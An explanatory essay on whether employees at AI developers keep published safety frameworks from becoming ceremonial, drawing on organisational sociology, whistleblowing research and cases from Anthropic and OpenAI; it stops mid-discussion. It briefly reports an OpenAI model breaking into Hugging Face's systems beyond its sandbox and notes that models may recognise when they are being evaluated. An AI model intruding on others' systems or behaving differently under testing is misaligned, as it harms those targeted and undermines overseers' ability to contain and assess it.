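# Do safety-minded employees stop AI developers from adopting safety policies in name only?

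## What is decoupling, and who is assumed not to see it?

In the sociology of organisations, decoupling means a lasting gap between an organisation's formal policy and what the organisation does. For example, a company can publish an environmental code and keep buying from the same suppliers. A policy is ceremonial, or empty, if the company adopted it for the approval it brings and it has little effect on decisions. A substantive policy changes decisions, including costly ones. The companies that build the most capable AI systems now publish policies on severe risk, and it is fair to ask whether these policies change what the companies do. Unlike in the usual case, many of an AI developer's own researchers read the policy and can judge whether colleagues follow it, and they can find another job and speak in public.

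A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it will then apply. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic originally committed to apply stricter safeguards once a model passed a capability threshold, for instance in biology, and not to train beyond certain thresholds without them. *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026), from the Italian site TuttoTech, reports that version 3.0 of February 2026 dropped this automatic pause. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced a revision under which OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A system that reaches the "High" level needs adequate safeguards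 before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Google DeepMind has a broadly similar Frontier Safety Framework.

The clearest sign that a framework is substantive is that work stops because of it. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said that people would be "unable to proceed with their workloads" until training runs met the requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. A few weeks earlier, another OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company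 that hosts AI models, so the pause was probably due to embarrassment as well as the framework.

### Why organisations keep policy and practice apart

The standard account of decoupling comes from *Institutionalized Organizations*, by the Stanford sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977). Formal organisations were spreading through every part of modern life, yet researchers who went inside them kept finding broken rules and decisions that nobody had implemented. Meyer and Rowan asked why organisations had so many rules if the rules did so little to coordinate the work.

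People in modern societies hold settled beliefs about what a proper organisation contains, such as a personnel department or a safety programme. Meyer and Rowan call these beliefs myths, meaning that people take them for granted whether or not anyone has shown that the structures work. An organisation that adopts the expected structure gains legitimacy, which brings it resources and shields its conduct from questions. An organisation without the structure looks negligent. In workplace safety, for example, Meyer and Rowan say that an organisation needs a No Smoking sign to avoid charges of negligence, whether or not anybody enforces it.

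The structure an organisation is expected to have can conflict with its work. General rules fit particular cases badly, spending on appearances takes money from production, and different audiences want contradictory structures. Meyer and Rowan considered four responses and thought each only a partial solution. An organisation can refuse the expected structure and lose the support that came with it. It can conform rigidly and cut itself off from outside dealings, until everyone notices that it no longer functions. It can admit that the structure does not suit the work, which discredits the structure, or it can promise reform and so concede that the present arrangement is not valid. The stable solution is to keep the structure and let the work proceed independently of it.

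Managers maintain decoupling by delegating to professionals and not checking their work. They also state goals vaguely, or define them as activities instead of results. In Meyer and Rowan's example, hospitals treat patients and try to ignore information on cure rates. Managers inspect rarely and only as a formality, because a real inspection would document the gap between policy and practice.

Meyer and Rowan expected organisations' practices to match their formal policies more closely where customers can easily evaluate the output, and they listed research and development units among the organisations whose output is hard to appraise. An AI developer seems to belong in both groups. Users can quickly tell whether a model writes working code, but they have no comparable way to tell whether the developer has contained the model's most dangerous abilities, so one would expect decoupling to be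 easy on the safety side of the business.

Vague goals make a safety framework hard to check from inside, because employees can compare practice only with definite terms. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads Anthropic's 2026 version as a plan that the company can change at any time, with hardly anything in it that binds. If that is right, the company has little left to violate. But this reading seems too sweeping for the safety roadmap that accompanies the policy, which has included at least one specific goal. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company had aimed to have, by January 2027, an internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters that at least matched the combined findings of its outside bug-bounty participants. It declared the goal complete in October 2026. Anthropic's own red-teamers,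 the staff who attack the safeguards to test them, could presumably say whether that is true, while outsiders mostly have to take the company's word.

Decoupling need not be deliberate. In *Faking it or muddling through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) drew on 359 interviews in and around 17 multinational corporations and found that firms under identical pressures decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without firmwide coordination, some of the decoupling was intentional and some emerged unintentionally. So a gap between a developer's safety framework and its launches would, on its own, be weak evidence that executives had meant the framework to be for show.

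### Insiders who see and cooperate

In Meyer and Rowan's account of decoupling, outsiders are incurious more than deceived. Accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government agencies accept credentials at face value and avoid inspecting. Insiders take part too. Staff avoid awkward facts, keep quiet about the ones they meet, and overlook anomalies. The committed among them also work things out of public view, by informal and often irregular means, so that the job gets done and nobody is publicly embarrassed. Meyer and Rowan insist that such good faith is "in no way fraudulent".

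People can hardly decouple rules from work without some idea of where the two diverge. *Uninhibited Institutionalisms* similarly argues against seeing employees as unthinking rule-followers, because people who enacted a template without reflection would carry it deep into their daily work and be bad at building ceremonial façades. So Meyer and Rowan's theory assumes that insiders cooperate, but does not require them to be unaware of the gap.

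*What Lies Behind Organizational Facades and How Organizational Facades Lie* (Abrahamson and Beaumard, 2008) describes employees who helped maintain a facade for self-interested reasons. They worked at "Sogenious Labs", a fictitious name for the American research outpost of a French industrial group. Headquarters, 8,000 miles away, demanded that the laboratory align its projects with the group's strategy. The engineers spent two weeks making slides that mixed old material with new and unfinished work with finished work. Interns noticed that the visiting executives had seen some of the slides before. Nobody denounced anybody, because everyone had distorted the facts a little and anyone who denounced a colleague would have been denounced in return. The executives were delighted and held the laboratory up as a model for other subsidiaries. Its staff then went back to their old projects.

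The façade at Sogenious held even though everyone who mattered there could see behind it. But the engineers stood to gain budgets and territory from it, and nothing in the account suggests that any of them thought the pretence endangered people. Employees at an AI developer might think that it does. Abrahamson and Beaumard count employees among a façade's audience, and list quitting and suing among the ways stakeholders respond when they discover what is behind it. A single disguised case cannot show how often staff go along with a façade or oppose it.

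If some insiders withhold their cooperation, they first stop overlooking problems. An engineer, for example, puts in writing that a test was unfinished when the model shipped. Some of the people who used to fix problems behind the scenes also stop doing so. Managers had kept inspections rare, but these insiders now inspect the work every working day, and the company cannot easily dismiss them because it needs them to build the product. Decoupling is then no longer a comfortable solution, and the organisation is left with the four partial ones.

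An AI developer also has a fifth option because it writes its own safety framework and can rewrite it, whereas Meyer and Rowan treat the expected rules as largely beyond any single organisation's control. Anthropic's earlier policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, implied a temporary pause in training if safety procedures fell behind. Under the 2026 version, as The Indian Express explained in *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, the company would not stop developing a model it classed as dangerous if a competitor had already released one as good or better. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave competition as the reason. The revision doesn't prove that the old promise had been empty, but it does show that a developer can close the gap between policy and practice by changing the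 policy. Recoupling, which field researchers have observed in other kinds of organisation, instead brings practice into line with a policy that had been ceremonial. Employees who refuse to keep up appearances might bring about recoupling, or they might only lead the developer to write a more candid policy.

### Policies that people follow and that still fail

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that the familiar gap between policy and practice hides a more common and more consequential gap between means and ends. As demands for accountability and transparency grow, organisations come under pressure to do what their policies prescribe, and many comply. The result can be means–ends decoupling, in which people carry out a policy faithfully but it does little for its stated goal.

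A developer would show policy–practice decoupling if it promised to finish its dangerous-capability tests before every release and then shipped a model with the tests half done. The nearest example of means–ends decoupling is Anthropic's testing for biological risk. Anthropic ran the tests its policy called for, but by its own account, as TuttoTech relays it, the available tests could neither rule out a high level of risk nor show one with certainty, so the thresholds did not work well as red lines. The example is partial because Anthropic did put its stricter safeguards against biological and chemical weapons in place.

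The distinction matters for what employees can do. An engineer on the launch team can see a skipped test and point to the line in the policy that requires it. A test that is run properly but measures the wrong thing breaks no rule, and perhaps nobody can see the failure. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may be more widespread than the company believes. The researchers who build the tests are the most likely to suspect such a problem, but they would be in a weaker position than the engineer because colleagues could dispute their technical judgement in good faith.

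Bromley and Powell also name three consequences to look for when it is unclear how means connect to ends: internal structures grow more complex, reform never ends, and resources shift away from core goals. Something like the first two appears at AI developers. OpenAI revised its framework in 2025 and was rewriting it again in August 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes four layers of protection, a safety review before each new stage, an advisory group, and a board committee above it. But a company would build similar structures if it had really learned, as OpenAI says it did from the Hugging Face incident, not to rely on sandboxing alone (running a model in a sealed-off computing environment) to contain its models. The pattern therefore fits Bromley and Powell's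 account but does little to confirm it.

### When the promoter expects only ceremony

All of these writers assume that whoever promotes a policy wants people to carry it out. Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen (2024), in *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?*, doubt this. Someone who says "we must perform well on this metric" may believe in the metric, not care what happens next, or be sceptical but want compliance anyway. A sceptic may also privately hope that everyone will pay the metric lip service and get on with the real work, which Ramoglou and colleagues call the institutional game. Promoters cannot admit to playing it without losing face, so they rely on a shared background to convey what they leave unsaid. Newcomers pick up that background by watching senior people praise a policy and ignore it without consequences.

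Their main case is an international development charity whose UK head office began to count "beneficiaries". The Asia office took the number seriously, so it dropped advocacy and small experimental projects, whose beneficiaries are hard to count, and repeated projects that raised the total. The number of toilets went up, with hardly any evidence that local people's health improved. The UK director then told the researchers that he had only ever wanted the figure to give supporters a sense of scale, and was frustrated that some staff had come to treat it as the most important thing. Ramoglou and colleagues call a misunderstanding like this an institutional accident. The director's account may be self-serving, however, since he gave it after the metric had done damage.

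Ramoglou and colleagues restrict their argument to auditing and accounting practices. They exclude policies that express an ethical commitment, where they welcome the shrinking room for decoupling. A safety framework has an ethical aim but also involves a good deal of measurement, so it partly fits both categories. Executives could in principle publish one for investors and governments and trust the staff to understand that it was not meant literally. But people who joined because of a developer's safety promises are unlikely to share the background needed to know that the promises should be discounted, and Ramoglou and colleagues note that employees may be reluctant to decouple, chiefly where social responsibility is at stake. The staff's literal reading, which the public shared, would count as an accident only from the executives' point of view.

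### Which employees count as an audience

An employee who stops cooperating can broadly either leave the organisation because of its conduct (exit) or try to change that conduct by objecting, internally or in public (voice). An objection may carry more weight when the employee could credibly leave. A non-disparagement agreement, a contract term that forbids current or former employees to criticise the company, can stop them from objecting publicly even after they leave.

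Not every employee can use these to much effect. The internal audience consists of employees whose approval the organisation needs and who can compare its policy with its practice. A contractor who sees a launch go wrong up close may not meet the first condition, because the organisation can replace them within a week. A highly valued chip engineer may not meet the second, because they never see a safety test.

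A safety-minded employee is a member of staff, in any team, for whom the developer's conduct on severe AI risk is a reason to join, stay or leave. Team membership is a poor guide to this motive. Somebody on the safety team may see the work as just an interesting technical job, while an engineer who keeps the training clusters running may have turned down better pay elsewhere because of the developer's safety framework. Reorganisations can also change who counts as safety staff without changing anyone's reasons for working there. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI placed its safety department under a vice president responsible for both research and safety, as the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ reported in *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*. A count of departures from safety teams will therefore miss some people who left over safety and include others who left for unrelated reasons.

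## How could employees make an empty safety policy costly?

A developer that ignores its own safety framework can release models sooner and spend less on testing. Safety-minded employees can reduce or eliminate that gain if their reaction harms the company enough. They can leave, bargain harder, work less, object, or tell outsiders what they have seen.

### What the company stands to lose

When a researcher leaves, a project slows until the company finds a successor and the successor learns the job. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, applied research on labour bargaining to AI staff and thought they had a strong position, because replacements were hard to find and the organisations could not run on a skeleton crew. Belfield quotes Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, telling researchers in 2019 to "vote with their feet", since there were too few of them to go around. A researcher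 who leaves may also join a competitor and speed up its work. Some start a competitor themselves, as Anthropic's founders did after leaving OpenAI.

Recruitment can suffer too, because candidates ask employees what the company is like. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, claimed in late 2026 that AI companies fear their staff will conclude that "they're the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire people. Wiblin was arguing for more such pressure, so this is an advocate's judgement. However, despite OpenAI's bad reputation among people who care about safety, his own charity's job board was still listing the company's jobs at the time of the forum discussion *80,000 Hours should remove OpenAI from the job board*. Critics there objected that the board did not warn applicants about OpenAI's conduct on safety and towards its employees, and the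 person who runs the board agreed that the company had shown "a significant level of manipulativeness".

Employees who stay can ask for more money. Someone who accepted a lower salary because of the developer's safety promises has no reason to keep accepting it once those promises look empty, although how much pay people give up for a responsible employer is an empirical question. If 100 employees each wanted another $100,000 a year, the company would pay an extra $10m a year even if nobody left. Others might put in less effort, which managers would find hard to notice. Meyer and Rowan described organisations whose practices are decoupled from their formal policies as depending on committed staff who sort out problems informally, so losing this extra effort would hurt an organisation with an empty policy more than most.

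Employees can slow a launch by objecting internally. For example, an evaluator might refuse to sign a test report, or an engineer might ask for a written explanation of why the launch can go ahead. These objections take up time that the company hoped to save by ignoring the policy. At a company with revenue of $200m a year, a two-week delay postpones at most about $8m of revenue.

Finally, employees can take the matter to a regulator, a customer or a journalist. A regulator may have little to enforce. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warned that releasing a model without following the company's own safety protocol might not break any existing law. California, Illinois and New York have passed AI laws since then, but Wiblin says that a federal bill drafted by Anthropic would undo most of them, partly by barring states from requiring developers to publish safety plans or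 report incidents. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the part that overrides state law. Customers can put more reliable pressure on some companies than on others. Belfield expected firms that sell to the general public, such as Google, to be more sensitive to public opinion than firms with a few large clients, such as the data-analysis contractor Palantir.

Employees expose corporate misconduct fairly often. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007) found that employees had revealed 19 percent of the American corporate frauds it examined, compared with 16 percent for industry regulators and 14 percent for the media. These are shares of detected frauds, so they do not give the chance that an employee will expose any particular fraud. Fraud is also illegal, and the paper found that the rewards available to whistleblowers in frauds against the government affect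 detection. An employee who reports an empty safety policy may not be able to point to a broken law or expect a reward.

### When an empty policy pays

One can combine the main costs in a simple condition. Counting everything over the same period, an empty policy pays if

S > N·s·d·l·K + p·D

The table defines the symbols and gives each an invented value, which describes no actual company.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
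|---|---|---|
| S | what the company saves by not following the policy | at most $50m |
| N | number of staff | 500 |
| s | share of staff who are safety-minded | 40% |
| d | share of those who can detect the gap | 50% |
| l | share of those who leave because of it | 10% |
| K | cost to the company of each departure | $5m |
| p | chance of a damaging disclosure | 0.5 |
| D | cost of that disclosure | $100m |

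Of the 500 employees, 200 are safety-minded, 100 of these can see the gap between policy and practice, and 10 of those leave. At $5m each, the departures cost $50m. This cost per departure, K, includes project delays, recruiting a successor and whatever a rival gains, so it can be well above a year's salary. A 50% chance of losing $100m through disclosure adds an expected $50m. The empty policy lets the company avoid a three-month delay. That delay would cost $50m, a quarter of its $200m annual revenue, only if every sale depended on the delayed model. The empty policy therefore has an expected cost of $100m and saves at most $50m.

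The $50m ceiling excludes the loss of customers who switch to a rival during the delay and don't come back, which is probably what executives fear most. If the company also lost a fifth of its revenue for the following two years, S would rise from $50m to $130m, and the empty policy would save more than it cost. The result is just as sensitive to l and p, which are the hardest values to estimate. If 2 percent of the informed employees left and the chance of disclosure were 10 percent, the cost would fall to $20m. S also tends to grow with revenue, so the same ten departures might not deter a much larger company.

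The condition omits several things. Higher pay for those who stay and lower effort would both add to the cost of an empty policy, while internal objections would reduce S. The condition also ignores the link between departures and disclosure, since a person who has already left has less to lose by talking. And it treats every departure as equally damaging. A company can probably replace ten people from ten different teams one at a time, but if the ten made up its whole biological-testing team, the testing would stop. Much larger collective departures are possible. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was soon back in the job. Their grievance was not an empty safety framework, but any board facing a threat like that would consider the combined effect of losing those employees.

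Some managers share the staff's concern about the risks and may enforce the framework even where an empty one would burden the developer less. An outsider who sees a developer following its framework therefore can't conclude that pressure from employees was the reason. The condition also compares an empty policy only with a substantive one, so it leaves out the developer's option of rewriting the framework.

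### Leaving and objecting

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* that when discontented people leave an organization, fewer remain to object. At an AI developer, the people who would argue hardest for the safety framework are probably also among the first to leave, and their successors may not know that anything is wrong. Yet Hirschman also thought that "the effectiveness of the voice mechanism is strengthened by the possibility of exit". Executives have more reason to listen to employees who could easily resign.

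In *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, Gehlbach (2006) used game theory to show how both claims can be true. In the model, an organisation's leaders and members disagree about a policy x, which ranges from 0 to 1. Members receive x and leaders receive 1 − x. For a safety framework, 0 could mean that the company ignores it and 1 that the company does everything the staff want. If the members leave, they receive a and the leaders receive b (Gehlbach uses other letters). Because a + b is less than 1, both sides always prefer some policy to the members leaving.

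Members first decide whether to organise, which subtracts w from their payoff. If they don't, the leaders make a take-it-or-leave-it offer just good enough to keep them, so x = a. If they do, the two sides bargain and split the gains from staying together equally, so x = (1 + a − b)/2. Organising therefore raises x by (1 − a − b)/2, and members organise only if w is less than this.

Suppose that a and b are both 0.2 and that organising reduces the staff's payoff by 0.2. Unorganised staff would get 0.2, while organised staff get 0.5, or 0.3 after subtracting 0.2 for organising, so they organise. If rival companies then start offering good jobs and a rises to 0.6, unorganised staff get 0.6. Organising would get them 0.7, or only 0.5 after the same subtraction, so they stay quiet. Easy exit has reduced voice, as Hirschman feared. But the policy has moved in the staff's favour, from 0.5 to 0.6,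 because the leaders must now offer more to keep anyone. A quiet workforce with good alternatives may therefore have more influence than a vocal one without them.

If departures hurt the leaders more, b falls and the staff gain more by organising. This supports Belfield's view that scarce talent gives AI staff bargaining power, and suggests that scarcity encourages staff to object as well as making their departures more damaging to leaders.

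Nobody leaves in Gehlbach's model, because the leaders always concede enough to prevent it. Gehlbach notes that this depends on members being identical and everyone knowing everyone's preferences. Even so, it suggests that we shouldn't judge employees' influence by counting resignations, since a successful threat to leave produces none. A more serious problem with applying the model here is that its leaders deliver the policy they agree to. A developer with an empty framework might offer 0.6 on paper and deliver 0.1, and staff who cannot check would stay because they expect 0.6.

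Hirschman thought loyalty kept people from leaving and so encouraged them to object. Gehlbach separates two kinds of loyalty. An employee who would feel like a traitor for leaving has a lower a, so the leaders can concede less. An employee who feels responsible for making the company live up to its mission has a lower w, and may get a better policy as a result. A company that asks staff to trust its leadership encourages the first kind, intentionally or not.

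Leaders can also try to change how easily members can speak out or leave. Gehlbach finds that they typically have an incentive to suppress voice but may or may not want to suppress exit, because making it harder to leave reduces what leaders must concede but also makes members more likely to organise. Dictators have often allowed critics to emigrate while cracking down on dissent at home. A company does something similar, on a far smaller scale, if it pays an unhappy researcher generously to leave and sign a non-disparagement agreement.

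### Who speaks first

Gehlbach assumes that members manage to organise whenever they would benefit from it. In practice, everybody who wants a real safety policy benefits if somebody speaks up, but the person who speaks bears most of the cost. Suppose 100 employees would each value a working policy at $20,000, and the first to object can expect to lose $200,000 in pay and prospects. Together they would gain $2m, ten times the cost, but none of them would gain by going first.

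The first employee to speak up can face severe consequences. Fulcrum Inquiry (2007), a consultancy, cites a finding by Dyck and colleagues that in 82 percent of cases with an identified employee whistleblower, that person alleged that they had been fired, had quit under duress or had had their responsibilities significantly altered. These are allegations, and employees who stayed anonymous may have fared better. But colleagues deciding whether to speak will notice such cases, and they will have noticed that OpenAI fired three safety researchers in 2026. According to Wiblin, the company cited a breach of trust without saying exactly what it was, and later reporting traced the firings to a leak investigation. Even if OpenAI had good grounds, the uncertainty could make others more cautious.

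People may also stay silent because they assume that someone else will speak. *The voice bystander effect* (Hussain, Shu and colleagues, 2019) found that employees were less willing to raise a problem when they thought others knew about it too. The researchers surveyed 132 employees and their managers at a large electronics company, then ran experiments with 163 undergraduates and 440 working adults, according to the University of Maryland's business school (Maryland Smith, 2019). The effect remained after they controlled for whether people felt safe speaking and whether they thought it would make a difference. They expected the effect to be strongest where an employee's peers got on well with managers, presumably because any of them could then easily raise the matter. A friendly laboratory where everyone has read the safety framework would fit that description. However, none of these studies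 concerned catastrophic risk, and people might behave differently when they believe lives are at stake.

Because of the bystander effect, p may be hardly higher for a developer with hundreds of informed employees than for one with dozens. If each of the 100 informed employees in the worked example independently had a 0.7 percent chance of making a damaging disclosure, the chance of at least one disclosure would be 1 − 0.993^100, or about 50 percent. With 200 informed employees, it would be about 75 percent. But if each person became half as likely to speak because twice as many people knew, the chance of at least one disclosure would stay at about 50 percent.

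Employees may find it easier to speak up after a coworker has done so. *Every voice has its bright and dark sides* reports an experiment and a study that surveyed people repeatedly in daily life. In both, seeing a coworker speak up was associated with observers feeling inspired and then speaking up themselves. With an open letter, nobody has to go first, because the signatories all speak at once. Several current and former employees of AI companies signed such a letter in 2024, calling for a "right to warn" about advanced AI.

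Some people don't regard speaking up as a burden. In a later essay, also called *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, Hirschman wrote that he had underrated voice and that the burden of using it can turn into a benefit. An employee who joined in order to make AI safer may see objecting as part of the job. A few such people are enough to start an objection, but they may have to do it repeatedly. In 2018, two anonymous Google employees who opposed a censored search engine for China complained of "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole" in an email that Belfield quotes.

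### When employees have little effect

Employees can only react to a gap they notice. If the company showed its test results to so few people that d fell from 50 percent to 5 percent, the worked example would have one departure instead of ten. Disclosure would probably become less likely too, since fewer people would have anything to disclose. Vague wording in the framework also lowers d.

Staff may also see the gap and not care enough to act. The best evidence on this in Belfield's review is a small survey of British technology workers. Among those working in AI, 16 percent said they had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 percent of all technology workers. A value of 10 percent for l therefore looks reasonable, but the comparison is loose. The survey's figures could be too high for l because they cover whole careers and harmful products in general.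 They could also be too low because they include people who had never seen anything objectionable at work, while l covers only safety-minded employees who have seen the gap.

Other employees care but cannot afford to act. One reason is that employees who own company shares lose money if a disclosure damages the company. According to Athens CEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few Whistle-blowers* (2016), companies often give stock options to rank-and-file employees to discourage them from publicly reporting violations of financial rules. That motive is hard to establish because companies also grant options to attract and keep staff, but options could keep employees quiet even if companies didn't intend them to.

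Lastly, the company may be able to replace the people who leave. In 2020 Belfield expected the supply of AI talent to grow, though perhaps no faster than demand, and estimates of its size ranged from 22,400 to 300,000 people. He also expected staff to lose some bargaining power if companies moved from research towards implementation, which needs less specialised skill. AI systems that could do part of the research would also weaken their bargaining power. Employees who are easy to replace, such as contractors on short contracts, can still disclose information to journalists, but their resignations are much less of a threat. If K were $500,000 instead of $5m, the ten departures would cost $5m, which the company in the example earns in about nine days.

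## What happened in other organisations when insiders saw the gap?

In field studies, some employees made their organisation follow a policy it had adopted for show, while others resigned themselves to the gap between policy and practice, defended it or took advantage of it. Most of these studies cover a single organisation, so they are better evidence of how an outcome came about than of how common it is.

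### Staff hired to run an empty policy

A policy that exists for show still creates work, because somebody has to write the reports, keep the records and talk to the inspectors. Managers can add these tasks to existing staff's duties or hire specialists, who often care about the subject.

Tilcsik (2010), in *From Ritual to Reality*, followed a government agency in a post-Communist country that officially adopted a new budgeting method while its officials went on drawing up budgets in the old way. To keep up appearances, the agency brought in people who could work with the new method, and these people believed in it. Tilcsik calls them "the reformists". According to Vo, Culié and Mounoud (2016), in *Microfoundations of decoupling*, the reformists competed for power inside the agency. As they gained it, the agency began to use the new method in practice.

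Meyer and Rowan had presented decoupling as the stable solution, but at this agency it undermined itself. The officials could perhaps have prevented that by hiring people who understood the method and didn't care whether anyone used it. But such people are hard to identify in an interview, and they would probably be less convincing to visitors.

An AI developer could go through the same sequence. Suppose it publishes a safety framework mainly to reassure governments. It then hires thirty people to test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and many people with that skill learned it because the danger worried them. For the first year, managers accept their reports but launch on schedule regardless of the findings. Three years later, one of the thirty runs the testing department, another sits on the committee that approves launches, and most of their colleagues have never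 worked at a company without dangerous-capability tests. The framework now affects decisions, although no executive decided on this.

The main doubt about this parallel is whether safety-minded employees would stay long enough. Reformists gain influence by outlasting other people, and a safety researcher who can easily find another job may leave after the first launch that ignores the tests. Tilcsik's study also covers only one agency, and growing support for market-minded ideas across post-Communist governments probably helped the reformists there. AI safety researchers can't count on a similar political shift in their favour.

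A policy may stay empty if managers give the work to people who never asked for it. Vo and colleagues cite fieldwork by Lounsbury (2001) on recycling at colleges and universities. Employees who had recycling added to their existing work showed little interest in it, and the programmes amounted to little more than a few blue bins around campus. So it matters whether a developer recruits specialists for its safety tests or adds the tests to the duties of engineers already busy with the launch.

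Insiders who believe in a programme can also fail to close the gap. Vo and colleagues studied a multinational company with 200 plants and 40,000 employees. An acquisition in 2001 had doubled its size, and it wanted to assure financial analysts that it could manage the transition. A prestigious consulting firm recommended knowledge management, a fashionable idea at the time, which meant collecting what employees knew and sharing it across the company. Top managers called this a strategic lever but spent little on it. The company set up two online portals, which hardly anyone used, and appointed about fourteen knowledge managers, many of them part-time. One of the researchers spent a day with the team every two weeks from 2004 to 2008. She then interviewed the seven most committed knowledge managers in two sessions of two hours each.

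The seven reacted in four ways. Alex and Tom (all names are pseudonyms), whom Vo and colleagues call missionaries, tried to make the programme real. Tom toured the plants in his region giving training, and Alex went to meetings to persuade technical experts to contribute documents. "I'm not in a senior enough position to implement KM in this company," Alex said. He had a nervous breakdown and spent time in hospital, and both men eventually quit.

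Carol and Helen promoted their portal to colleagues as if to customers. Visits rose and their managers were pleased, though it was unclear whether anyone shared more knowledge as a result. Mary and Kathy, who resented the programme, put as little time into it as they could. Christina kept asking experts for documents and emailing updates to plant staff without worrying whether they read them. She knew the programme was "only for decoration" and said this didn't demotivate her at all.

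None of the seven closed the gap, even though the researcher had chosen the most committed people she could reach. Their position probably explains the difference from the reformists. An agency has to produce a budget every year, so whoever runs the budgeting method is close to decisions about money. The plants could run well without the portals. There were about fourteen knowledge managers for 40,000 employees. Each had nearly 3,000 colleagues to persuade and no authority over any of them. Some of the experts had been at the company for 25 years.

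A safety team at an AI developer has something like the reformists' access to decisions if a model cannot ship until the team has signed the test report. If launch managers can read the report and ship anyway, the team's members are closer to Alex and Tom. They might also be tempted by Carol and Helen's solution, and report how many tests they ran last quarter instead of which launches the tests delayed.

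The knowledge management case differs most from AI safety in its stakes. Nobody at the multinational thought an unused portal would get people killed, and no journalist would have printed Alex's complaints. An AI safety researcher in the same position has an audience outside the company, but that may not be enough if the developer can carry on without the researcher, as the multinational did without Alex and Tom.

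### Staff who don't want the policy enforced

Unlike the insiders at the agency, teachers at one urban elementary school wanted to keep the gap. *The Myth Incarnate* (Hallett, 2010) reports a two-year ethnography of the school. It had endorsed accountability, the idea that teachers should answer for what their pupils learn, but let teachers run their classrooms largely as they chose. A new principal then began to enforce accountability. This was recoupling under pressure from above, and the teachers fought the result, which they called "turmoil".

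The teachers had each developed routines that depended on nobody checking whether they followed the rules, and enforcement took away a freedom that they regarded as part of being a professional. An engineer at an AI developer who has always shipped without waiting for the biology tests might react similarly when the company starts to make everyone wait. Some safety researchers might too, because those who think the framework prescribes the wrong tests may have been quietly running better ones, and strict enforcement would leave less time for them.

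Complaints from staff are therefore ambiguous evidence. If employees tell a journalist that the safety framework is a mess, the company may be ignoring the framework, or may have started to enforce it against people who liked things as they were. To tell which, an outsider would have to ask what the employees want the company to do differently.

As far as anyone knows, the teachers Hallett studied had not chosen the school because of its accountability policy. People who joined a developer because of its safety framework have less reason to resist enforcement, so the school is a better guide to how the rest of the workforce would react. It suggests that a developer that starts enforcing its framework should expect some opposition from inside, and that safety-minded employees may have to argue with colleagues as well as executives.

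Employees who neither close the gap nor defend it may simply stop respecting the policy. *The Dangers of Decoupling* (MacLean and Behnam, 2010) examines widespread deceptive sales practices at a large financial services firm in the American life insurance business. The firm kept its compliance programme separate from sales. Employees came to regard the programme as illegitimate, and misconduct became a normal part of the job. One can imagine a new salesperson who learns in training to explain every cost of an insurance policy, then notices that the colleagues who win bonuses don't. After a few months, the salesperson comes to see the training as a formality that everyone is supposed to ignore, and thinks anyone who follows it is naive.

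MacLean and Behnam based their theory on a firm where misconduct was already widespread. They did not study firms with equally empty compliance programmes but honest salespeople, so their study cannot show how often an empty programme leads to misconduct. Misconduct may also partly cause empty programmes, because a company that profits from deceptive selling has a motive to keep compliance weak.

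MacLean, Litzky and Holderness offer some broader support in *When Organizations Don't Walk Their Talk*, a later survey of 182 professionals in the pharmaceutical and financial services industries. Where companies had adopted a formal ethics programme without implementing it, employees were more likely to see the programme as illegitimate, feel that their employer had not met its obligations to them, be cynical about the organisation and behave unethically. But these are associations, and employees who are already cynical may be quicker to call an ethics programme empty.

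The insurer is the most worrying precedent for an AI developer, because its employees saw the gap and behaved worse as a result. A developer has many safety rules besides its published framework, such as who may copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) and what an engineer must log before giving a model internet access. If staff conclude that the framework is for show, they may start to treat these rules as optional too. This would eventually harm the developer, perhaps through a serious accident, but too late to push it towards honouring the framework.

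The problem could get worse as safety-minded employees leave. Strong public promises on safety may slow this down, since they keep attracting people who take them literally.

### Executives who learn that they can get away with it

Some of the best-informed insiders are executives and directors. In *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, Westphal and Zajac (2001) studied whether large American companies carried out the share buybacks they had announced. Investors tend to like buybacks, in which a company spends cash on its own shares, partly because they leave managers with less money to waste on needless expansion. But a buyback plan sets how many shares the company may buy, not when, so a company can announce one, benefit from the rise in its share price, and buy few shares or none.

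The 412 companies in the sample adopted 544 stock buyback plans between September 1986 and December 1990, compared with 148 in the previous five years. For each plan, Westphal and Zajac measured how much stock the company bought per year as a share of what it could still buy under the plan. The average was 9 percent. To find out which companies did least, they combined four measures into an index of the chief executive's power over the board, including how many directors had joined after the chief executive and whether the chief executive also chaired it. They also traced directors who sat on the boards of several companies, because these directors could have seen another company announce a buyback and not carry it out.

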